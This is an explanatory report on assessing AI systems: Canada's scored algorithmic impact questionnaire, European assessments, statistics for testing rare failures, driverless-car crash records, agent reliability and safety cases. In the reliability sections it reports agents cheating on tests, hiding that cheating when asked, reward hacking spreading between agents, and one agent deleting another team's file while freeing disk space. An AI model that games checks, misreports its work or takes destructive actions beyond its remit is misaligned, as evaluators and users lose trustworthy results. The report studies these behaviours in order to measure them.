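Canada's federal government has turned much of this process into a scored questionnaire. The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version.

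Risk questions fall into six areas. The sample questions below paraphrase the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The maximum scores are current, and the benefit department's scores are invented.

| Area | A sample question | Maximum | Department's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Does the programme serve equity-denied groups? | 22 | 12 |
| System | Who developed the system? | 17 | 7 |
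| Algorithm | Will the process be hard to interpret or explain? | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | Does the decision concern health, social assistance, immigration or another listed field? | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Can anyone reverse the effects of the decision? | 52 | 31 |
| Data | Will the system use personal information? | 55 | 33 |
| Raw impact score | | 169 | 96 |

The raw score of 96 is 57% of the maximum. Mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points and cover measures such as consultation, data checks, audit trails and a way for clients to challenge a decision. A department deducts 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more).

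Suppose the benefit department earns 62 points. It deducts 14.4 points, for a current score of 81.6, or 48% of the maximum, which puts the project in Level II. With 61 points, it would have stayed at 57%, in Level III.

| Level | Share of maximum | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | An assistant deputy minister (2024 draft) |
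| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | An assistant deputy minister (2024 draft) |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts and two independent reports | A human | The Treasury Board |

The peer review rules come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other two columns need more care because the government amended the underlying directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The rules on human decisions, and on approval at Levels III and IV, are the same in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and in the consultation draft for the amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*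 (2024). The 2023 text required no approval at Levels I and II, but the draft required it from an assistant deputy minister.

One mitigation point determines whether the benefit department can use the model as planned. The model may approve applications by itself in Level II, but Level III requires a human to make every final decision, which would rule out the instant approvals that justified the purchase.

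### Weak points in the scoring

The scoring method has other odd consequences. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score nothing for it and still earn 87% of the points, enough for the full deduction. Questions about data can add more to the raw score than questions about the effects on people. A department that raises its mitigation score from 10 points to 60 gets no credit for the improvement.

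Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should also choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but if the instruction is taken literally for risk questions, a department that knows less about its own system can receive a lower score.

Peer review is the main check on such problems. Reviewers compare the answers with the department's documents and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But they need not repeat the department's tests, and the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. Only Level I projects are exempt from peer review, so if a department wrongly scored a project at Level I, no reviewer would notice.

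The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps to prioritise the recalculation of claims report a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put the system in Level I, the lowest level. At the time, Level I did not require peer review, public notice or an analysis of effects on different groups. Comparing published scores requires checking which edition of the tool produced them. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126, so 40 points put a system in Level II instead of Level I, as it would today.

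### Three other methods

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk AI systems, once the duties for those systems apply. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on assessing the effects of AI systems on individuals and societies, but it is not legally binding in itself.

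| | GDPR Article 35 | AI Act Article 27 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs it | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one | Public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk system, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
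| What it covers | The processing and its purposes, whether it is necessary and proportionate, risks to people, and safeguards | How, how long and how often the organisation will use the system, who may be affected, specific harms, human oversight, and plans for when harm occurs | Intended uses, foreseeable misuse, data, the model, affected parties, benefits and harms, and measures to address them |
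| Who sees it | The organisation, and the regulator in some cases; no general duty to publish | The market surveillance authority receives the results; public bodies also register a summary | Whoever the organisation chooses |
| Whether it can stop a project | Yes, through the regulator | Not by itself | Only if the organisation's own managers decide so |

These methods differ most in the last row. Under the GDPR, an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing, and the regulator can forbid the processing. Under Article 27, an organisation notifies the authority but doesn't have to wait for approval. An authority may still act against the system under its other powers.

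The two European assessments also differ in scope. If the benefit department were in the EU, it would need the data protection assessment because it uses people's health records to make automated decisions about them. That assessment starts from the use of personal data, whereas the fundamental rights assessment starts from the use of the AI system and so should also cover what happens to applicants when officers are slow to correct the model. Article 27 lets the department build on its data protection assessment where the two overlap. The GDPR requires the department to seek the views of affected people "where appropriate", but Article 27 does not require it to consult them.

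Overlapping assessments can confuse the people who carry them out. After pilots of a Dutch assessment of algorithms and fundamental rights, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) published recommendations to clarify how the assessment relates to other impact, risk and conformity assessments and to explore aligning it with Article 27. The recommendations also included better coordination among public bodies, since several municipalities may use the same algorithm and each would otherwise assess it from scratch.

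### Evidence on quality and effect

Canada has the longest public record of scored assessments of this kind, but it is small. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted 22 published assessments in August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect, and nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps run the scheme, told Kaye that quality had improved but still varied. IT departments had often led the early assessments, and their staff may not have had the background to judge effects on rights. He and his colleague Dawn Hall thought teams with lawyers and subject specialists did better, but they offered no measurements and both have an interest in the scheme's success.

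The officials have criticised it, though. In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed peer review, the timing of publication and departments' reasons for automation among the challenges and risks. The government's 2023 revision added questions about why a department wanted to automate.

There is better evidence that publishing assessments helps outsiders. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, told Kaye that he was surprised to find an analysis of effects by gender, age and other characteristics published with one assessment. He and other lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system sorted applicants. They had asked for such documents before with little success.

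To find out what a published assessment can miss, Das and colleagues compared the assessment and peer review of Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications with applicants' discussions on Reddit, an online forum. The official documents emphasised transparency, procedural safeguards and limited impacts. Applicants could not tell how officials had reached decisions, so they pieced together explanations from one another's cases. They also experienced waiting as a harm in itself, which the assessment did not adequately capture. The benefit department could make the same mistake if it counted wrongful refusals but treated nine weeks without income as an administrative detail.

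People who post on Reddit about visas are probably more anxious or more unlucky than the average applicant, and their accounts can't show whether the sorting system caused a particular delay. The study is good evidence of a gap in what officials chose to assess, but weaker evidence of how many people the gap affects.

None of these studies compares systems that went through an assessment with similar systems that did not. Departments that write good assessments may just be careful ones that would have built good systems anyway. Kim and colleagues found that few methods of evaluating AI come with evidence that they work in practice, and this seems to be true of impact assessment too.

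### Criticisms and replies

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that the people involved in an assessment construct the "impacts" it measures. A company that chooses the measure largely decides what others can hold it accountable for. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition company that promises that its accuracy will differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. The measured impact is only an indirect sign of harm, so the company can keep that promise while some people suffer distress or lose money because the system repeatedly misidentifies them.

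Any assessment has to measure something, so the practical response is to change who chooses the measures. Applicants to the benefit department would probably have put waiting time first. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) treats "impact" and "harms and redress" as separate components of an assessment. This separation is useful because a department that has met its accuracy target would still have to explain what it will do for the person who was evicted.

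Another criticism is that the people who fill in an assessment usually work for the organisation that wants the project and have a launch date to meet. Over time they learn which answers cause trouble, and they can avoid those answers without lying. For example, a benefit official who has 61 mitigation points and needs 62 will look for one more measure that the department can truthfully claim, whether or not it protects anyone. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, makes the related point that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

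The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, worked with the NHS AI Lab on trials in UK healthcare. Its *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* defends impact assessments as a useful way to entrench accountability and an important step from principles to practice. The case of the immigration lawyers partly supports this, since outsiders found something they could use even in an assessment that officials wrote for their own purposes. It also suggests that publishing an assessment matters more than the score. The European Law Institute's rules go further than most current practice by including an expert audit, a supervisory authority and a route for complaints.

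Critics also object that assessments begin too late in the supply chain. By the time a department considers buying a model, workers have labelled its training data and data centres have used power and water to train it. The Canadian questionnaire covers the environmental effects of developing and running a system and who collected the training data, but not the pay or working conditions of the people who labelled it. A buyer may know little about its supplier's contractors and have even less control over them. That is a fair reason to address the problem through purchasing rules that apply to every supplier, but not to leave these harms out of the assessment. The benefit department could at least ask the supplier about them before signing a contract, and record any refusal to answer.

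### Foreseen harms and untested performance

The benefit department's finished assessment should show that the department foresaw the unnecessary waits, estimated that they would affect about 1,500 people a year, chose the five-day deadline in response, and had a named official accept the remaining risk. If the waits turn out to affect 6,000 people a year, the assessment will help readers judge whether the department ignored a warning or made a reasonable forecast that proved wrong.

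The reader will still not know whether the model works. The figure of 3 in 100 was an assumption, and consultation and documentation cannot confirm it. Someone has to run the model on real applications and count its errors. Even the Canadian questions about testing are mostly about whether and how a department has tested its system, and they set no maximum error rate. A department could answer them all truthfully, receive its mitigation points and still launch a model that fails to recognise 12 in every 100 clear applications.

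## Measuring reliability with tests and operating records

An error rate is easy to measure when errors are common. If a model fails to recognise 12 in every 100 clear benefit applications, a test of a few hundred cases will reveal it. The hospital's supplier, however, claims that its system for sorting patients' messages misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000. A short test of such a system will probably find no misses, and the assessor then has to decide how strongly that result supports the supplier's claim.

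### What a run without failures shows

Let p be the system's unknown miss rate, and suppose that it handles n urgent messages, each independent of the others. The chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 1 in 100 after 300 cases with no failures, and about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. The hospital's target under the exact formula is 2,995 urgent messages with no miss.

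This bound means that a system with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Only 2 in 100 of the hospital's messages are urgent, so finding 2,995 urgent ones means reading about 150,000 messages. If each of the three senior nurses on the panel spent 30 seconds on each message, the reading would take 3,750 hours in total. The hospital's working nurses already read every message by the end of the next working day, so they could save most of that time by passing only those that might be urgent to the panel, which would then judge a few thousand messages. However, the working nurses can see which messages the system has marked, and a nurse who trusts the system may skim the urgent messages it missed.

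A test that allows no misses will also fail many good systems. A system that misses 1 urgent message in 2,000 has half the miss rate the claim allows, yet its chance of handling 2,995 urgent messages without a miss is only 22%. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer to such systems, but the test then needs more messages.

| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Messages to read | Chance that a system missing 1 in 2,000 passes |
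|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 150,000 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 237,000 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 315,000 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 525,000 | 57% |

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 2,995 messages, finds one miss, and continues to 4,740 in the hope of finding no more. A system with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. Readers can't tell from the final count alone that the test was extended, so the assessor should ask for the test plan and its date.

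### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the test messages resemble those the system will meet in use. Suppose one urgent message in ten comes from a patient who plays down the symptoms ("sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing"), and the system misses 2% of these and none of the others. Its true miss rate is then 2 in 1,000, twice the limit. If the supplier built its test set from textbook descriptions of emergencies, the system could pass however many messages it was tested on. The best protection is to draw test messages at random from the hospital's own website. Even a random sample represents only the period it came from, and it doesn't measure how the system handles people who try to fool it.

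The messages also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 2,995 urgent messages came from 599 patients who wrote five each. A system that copes with one patient's way of writing will probably cope with the other four messages too, so they add less information than four messages from strangers would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

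Here m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between cases in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 5 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 2,995 messages are then equivalent to about 1,361 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 2.2 misses in 1,000. The hospital would need about 6,600 messages to restore the original bound.

The hospital cannot estimate r from a test with no failures to correlate. It would have to use a value estimated from an earlier version that did make mistakes, or avoid needing r by testing only one message per patient.

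The system must also stay the same while the hospital collects evidence. The hospital receives about 833 urgent messages a month, and a month without failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only 3.6 in 1,000. If the supplier updates the model every month, no version will build up enough evidence. Combining the months assumes that no update made the system worse, which is what the hospital wants to find out.

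Rather than start again, the hospital can save work by running the old and new versions on the same messages and reviewing only those on which they disagree. If the new version marks everything that the old one marked, it cannot have missed more. If it does not mark 40 messages that the old version marked, the panel can read those 40 in an afternoon.

### When the grader is wrong

When a system rarely fails, the person or model grading its results can make more mistakes than the system does. Suppose the hospital replaces its panel with an AI model that wrongly labels 1 in 200 non-urgent messages as urgent. Over a year, the model would mislabel 2,450 messages. If the system being tested correctly leaves 95% of those unmarked, it will appear to have missed about 2,330 urgent messages, when the claim allows nine. The panel would have to reread every apparent miss to make the count credible.

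The opposite mistake is more dangerous because nobody will look again at an urgent message that both the system and the grader missed. If the grader recognises only 80% of the urgent messages that the system misses, the number needed for a clean run rises from 2,995 to about 3,744. The hospital can estimate that percentage by slipping messages it knows to be urgent into the pile, though these may be easier to recognise than the ones that both the system and the grader miss, because someone has already recognised them.

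When failures are fairly common, a simple formula corrects for both kinds of mistake. Let c be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of good results that it wrongly flags. Then:

true failure rate = (observed failure rate − f) / (c − f)

If a grader flags 12% of a chatbot's answers, catches 90% of wrong ones and wrongly flags 3% of right ones (its false alarm rate), the true failure rate is (0.12 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 10%. The formula is much less useful when failures are rare, because the result then depends heavily on the exact false alarm rate, which few organisations know to within half a percentage point. If the grader flags 3.1% of answers, the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.1% with a false alarm rate of 3%, but about 0.7% with a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

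Automated checks can be much less accurate than they look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), who works at the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 AI models 23 hacking exercises in which a model passes by submitting a secret string. An audit of every run found that some models had looked up published solutions or read the answer from the testing equipment. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models honestly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. If the check passed every honest solution, it also passed about 21% of the runs without one.

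Using a model to read the record of each run can help detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems where cheating was easy and compared ways of detecting it with human review. A model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection little. Ambiguous cases remain a problem, because two human reviewers would also be most likely to disagree on them.

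Asking the system itself is less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that all five models cheated in a set of cybersecurity tests. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the models did not always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked, and reading their written reasoning did not expose every case. The institute had people check the runs behind its published capability results.

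### Failure rates too low to test

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest by the standards of safety engineering. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give once in a million demands as an example of what "rarely" might mean for a harmful failure, and say that conventional critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion. By the rule of three, the hospital would need 3 million urgent messages without a miss to support a claim of one in a million, which would take 300 years at 10,000 messages a year.

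Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that testing could not demonstrate the failure rates that aircraft software needs. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours without failing, which would take about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand. Building several versions of the program and combining their outputs by vote does not solve the problem, because calculating the combined failure rate would require assuming that the versions fail independently, and showing that takes as much testing as before.

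Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if we start out knowing almost nothing about a program and it runs for t hours without a failure, its chance of running for another t hours without one is only about one half. On that reasoning, a program that has run for a year without failing has about an even chance of getting through the next year, and is far from guaranteed to get through the next thousand years.

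*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

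### Adding what people already know

These calculations ignore everything that people know about a system before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those probabilities. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian methods, which require the assessor to state only one belief that the evidence can support. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with that belief.

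Suppose that records from earlier versions make the hospital's assessor 90% sure, before any testing, that the miss rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. In the most pessimistic case, out of 1,000 such systems, 900 have a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 100 are just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, where testing is least likely to catch them. After 830 urgent messages, about 828 of the first group and 44 of the second would have missed none. A system that missed none would therefore have a 95% chance of meeting the claim.

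The hospital could collect 830 urgent messages in a month, whereas the ordinary test takes three and a half months. The result is also the probability that the claim is true, which most readers wrongly think the ordinary bound gives them. But the test is shorter only because of the prior belief. An assessor who is 50% sure at the start would need 3,270 clean messages, more than the ordinary test requires. If the 90% prior came from the supplier's sales staff, the extra confidence is unjustified.

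With conventional software, engineers can justify a strong prior belief by understanding how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for current AI, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour through experiment and its workings are opaque. They recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly. For example, the hospital could add a rule that marks every message containing "chest pain", regardless of the model's output.

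Multiplying the two failure rates would be a mistake, though, because the model and the rule may miss the same messages. If the model misses 1 urgent message in 1,000 and the rule misses half, the pair misses 1 in 2,000 only if the two fail independently. Both may well miss a patient who writes "a bit of tightness, sorry to trouble you".

### Driverless cars as the fullest public record

Driverless taxis provide the fullest public evidence of how an AI system performs in operation. The US company Waymo publishes its mileage, its crash rates and the data outsiders need to check them. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

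That coincidence does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because the 275 million miles would have to include no deaths, and Waymo's main tables count deaths together with serious injuries. Crashes with either outcome are common enough to measure. Human drivers in the same areas have 0.21 of them per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show an improvement. Waymo reports 95% fewer than the human rate would predict, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With only 3 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

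The human crash rate is harder to work out than the mileage. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the places where it operates, excludes those on motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the adjusted human rate of 3.77. Without that adjustment, the rate would be about 74% lower.

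Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles, since a crash between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that the US rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a company's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate therefore makes its cars look far worse than they are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers fewer miles and counts a different outcome.

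| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Outcome | Crashes with any reported injury | Crashes that a person would typically report to the police |
| Waymo's crashes | About 183 | 64 |
| Difference from human drivers | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
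| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more, from a small sample |

For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two used different methods, though both depend on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the companies themselves file with the federal regulator. The gap between their San Francisco results shows why it is risky to quote one number for "safety". The two analyses measured different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's corrects for the riskier streets where its cars mostly drive.

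IIHS also had to decide which crashes to count, because companies had reported minor ones that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. Its researchers read the reports and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads, across all companies, were serious enough. A stricter or looser standard would have produced a different crash rate. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage.

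The record is fairly strong evidence that, on these roads in these cities, Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the local mix of human drivers. That mix includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the record doesn't show that the cars are better than a careful driver. The cities get little or no snow, and the human data can't be corrected for time of day. According to Quartz (2026), the cars also keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The mileage covers years of software releases, so a fault in the newest one could take a long time to show up in the average. Waymo uses a separate safety case, rather than these figures, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

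### Agents that must succeed every time

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. Developers often publish the share of tasks that an agent completes, but a business that uses the agent every day cares whether it will succeed every time. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸). If a developer lets the same agent try eight times and counts only the best result, it will look almost perfect.

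Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can differ in how consistently they handle a given task. One might always complete nine kinds of task out of ten and always fail at the tenth, while another might fail at random one time in ten, whatever the task. If a task is chosen at random from the ten kinds and repeated eight times, the first agent has a 90% chance of succeeding every time. The second has a 43% chance, assuming each attempt is independent. The first is also easier to work with, because staff can learn which tasks not to give it. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to repeat each task several times and publish the results for each task.

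Repeated test runs don't show how reliable an agent will be if it works under different conditions in practice. In Kouremetis's study, the share of runs in which models cheated fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions spelled out what counted as cheating and warned that it meant failure, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. A cheating rate therefore applies only to a model with a particular set of instructions, and changing a paragraph of text can alter it as much as changing the model. The study included 1,518 runs, one for each combination of model, task and instructions, so it gives a broad picture but can't show how consistently any model behaves on a given task.

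Reliability is also harder to measure when agents work together, because they can copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, meaning cheating to pass an automated check, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

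Since the experiments changed what agents saw and held other things constant, they are good evidence that exposure causes cheating, at least on tasks like these. They also undermine the usual calculations, which treat each agent as independent. If the correlation between agents in a network of 256 were only 0.1, the design effect would be 26.5, and the network would provide about as much evidence as ten agents working separately. A company that plans to use a team of agents has to test teams and count each team as one case.

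### Reading a published rate

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One measure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

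The figures support the conclusion that these two models behave very differently in these scenarios, since every model faced the same set and a gap of 62 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The figures are much weaker evidence for the order of the models near the top. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, may well be no worse than Astra. Comparing models this close scenario by scenario would be a better way to rank them than comparing their averages.

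For a buyer who wants to know how an agent will behave elsewhere, the number of scenarios tested matters more than the number of runs. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which helps to show whether an agent is consistent but adds no new situations. The buyer therefore has a sample of 25 scenarios, in 11 environments. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25, and they were a random draw from all the situations it might meet, it could still be prone to cheating in up to 11% of situations, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/25)).

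Gray Swan's researchers wrote the test items, so the items are not a random sample. The company keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents buyers from judging how closely the test resembles their own work. An average also gives all cheating equal weight, so deleting another team's file counts the same as taking a harmless shortcut. A model that can detect that it is being tested may also behave differently in use.

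Rates from other tests cannot supply the missing information. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The difference between this rate and Gray Swan's 0.8% does not show that OpenAI's models became more honest, because the tasks and the rules for what counts as cheating were different. The institute's count does allow readers to estimate the uncertainty in its rate. If the runs were independent, the plausible range would be about 11% to 18%, which includes the 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same tests.

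A buyer can use the tracker to choose two or three candidate agents and then test each on the buyer's own work. If an agent completed 300 different tasks drawn at random from the buyer's queue and a careful reviewer found no cheating, its cheating rate on that kind of work would probably be below 1%. The test would not rule out a rate just under 1%, so an agent that handled 1,000 such tasks a week could still cheat nearly ten times a week.

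## Building the argument that a system is safe

The hospital's message system could meet every figure in its specification and still leave patients waiting. Suppose it marks all 10,000 urgent messages a year, along with 24,500 that are not urgent, which is just within its limit on false alarms. Nurses then have about 95 marked messages a day, fewer than one in three of them urgent. At six minutes each, the messages take nine and a half hours to handle. If the rota allows eight hours of nursing time a day for the queue, the backlog grows daily and urgent patients wait in it.

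Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure rather than a component failure. Parts that each work as specified interact in a way nobody anticipated, often because the designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. Their examples include the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software and the banking collapse of 2008. They expect AI to make the problem worse, because a system that handles ordinary language becomes more entangled with the people around it than its designers may realise.

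Measuring reliability must therefore be combined with hazard analysis, which identifies how the system could lead to harm, and an argument that such harm won't occur, or will occur rarely enough.

### Two ways of looking for hazards

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail, what would happen to the patient, and how staff would notice.

| Part | Failure | Effect on the patient | How staff would notice | Remedy |
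|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website form | Cuts off messages at 1,000 characters | The system never receives the symptom in the last line | They wouldn't | Warn patients before they reach the limit |
| Link to the system | Stops working for an hour | Urgent messages arrive unmarked | Message counts at the two ends differ | Sound an alarm after five minutes |
| Model | Leaves an urgent message unmarked | Waits until a nurse reads the ordinary queue | A nurse reports it | Test before launch and sample afterwards |
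| Nurses' screen | Freezes on an old list | New urgent messages stay out of sight | The clock on the screen stops | Refresh automatically and show the time of the last update |

Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a way to identify hazardous control actions and the scenarios that produce them. Its developer, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, argues in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* that safety work should move from preventing component failures to enforcing safe behaviour by the whole system. Analysts start by naming the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets, and ask four questions about every control action.

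| Control action | What if it doesn't happen? | What if it happens and causes harm? | What if it comes too early or too late? | What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system marks a message | An urgent patient waits in the ordinary queue | It marks so many that urgent patients wait behind false alarms | The mark appears after the nurse has finished for the day | The mark disappears when the patient sends a second message saying "thanks" |
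| A nurse calls the patient | The nurse closes the message when nobody picks up | A violent partner answers the shared phone | The same-day clinic has already closed | The nurse hangs up before hearing about a second symptom |

Finally, the analysts ask why a sensible nurse or a working program might do each of these things. A nurse might close the message because the screen offers only "open" and "done", with no way to record an unanswered call.

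FMEA would probably miss the violent partner and the disappearing mark, because no part has failed in either case. STPA could well miss the 1,000-character limit. Analysts might find it by asking why the system left a message unmarked, but the method doesn't require them to check the website form field by field. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues used STPA to find previously unrecognised hazards in both a machine-learning system for monitoring prescriptions and face recognition in criminal justice. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failures, which is a reason for the hospital to use both FMEA and STPA.

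### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), safety cases have been in use for six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive industries. British regulators adopted them after a committee on workplace safety found in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date before or soon after they took effect.

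A common format for a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses for AI, consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is what the system's owner wants people to believe. Sub-claims divide it into parts small enough to support with evidence, and each argument is the reason the parts together establish the claim above them. An assumption is a claim the case relies on but does not support.

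*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds a side-claim to each step of the argument, stating when the step is valid. If a case argues that a system is safe because its owner has dealt with hazards A, B and C, the side-claim is that there are no other hazards. The paper also separates what the evidence measures from what the case needs to show. For example, during the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found more per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The count covered only aircraft that had survived, so it did not show that the fuselage needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that aircraft hit badly in the engine had not come back.

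A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it.

### A safety case for the hospital

A first version of the hospital's case might look like this.

| Part | Statement | Support |
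|---|---|---|
| Top claim | In the first year, no more than 20 of the 10,000 patients with urgent messages wait over four hours to speak to a nurse | Sub-claims A to C |
| Sub-claim A | The website delivers every message to the system | Matching daily counts during a four-week pilot |
| Sub-claim B | The system leaves fewer than 10 urgent messages unmarked | A test on 2,995 urgent messages with no misses |
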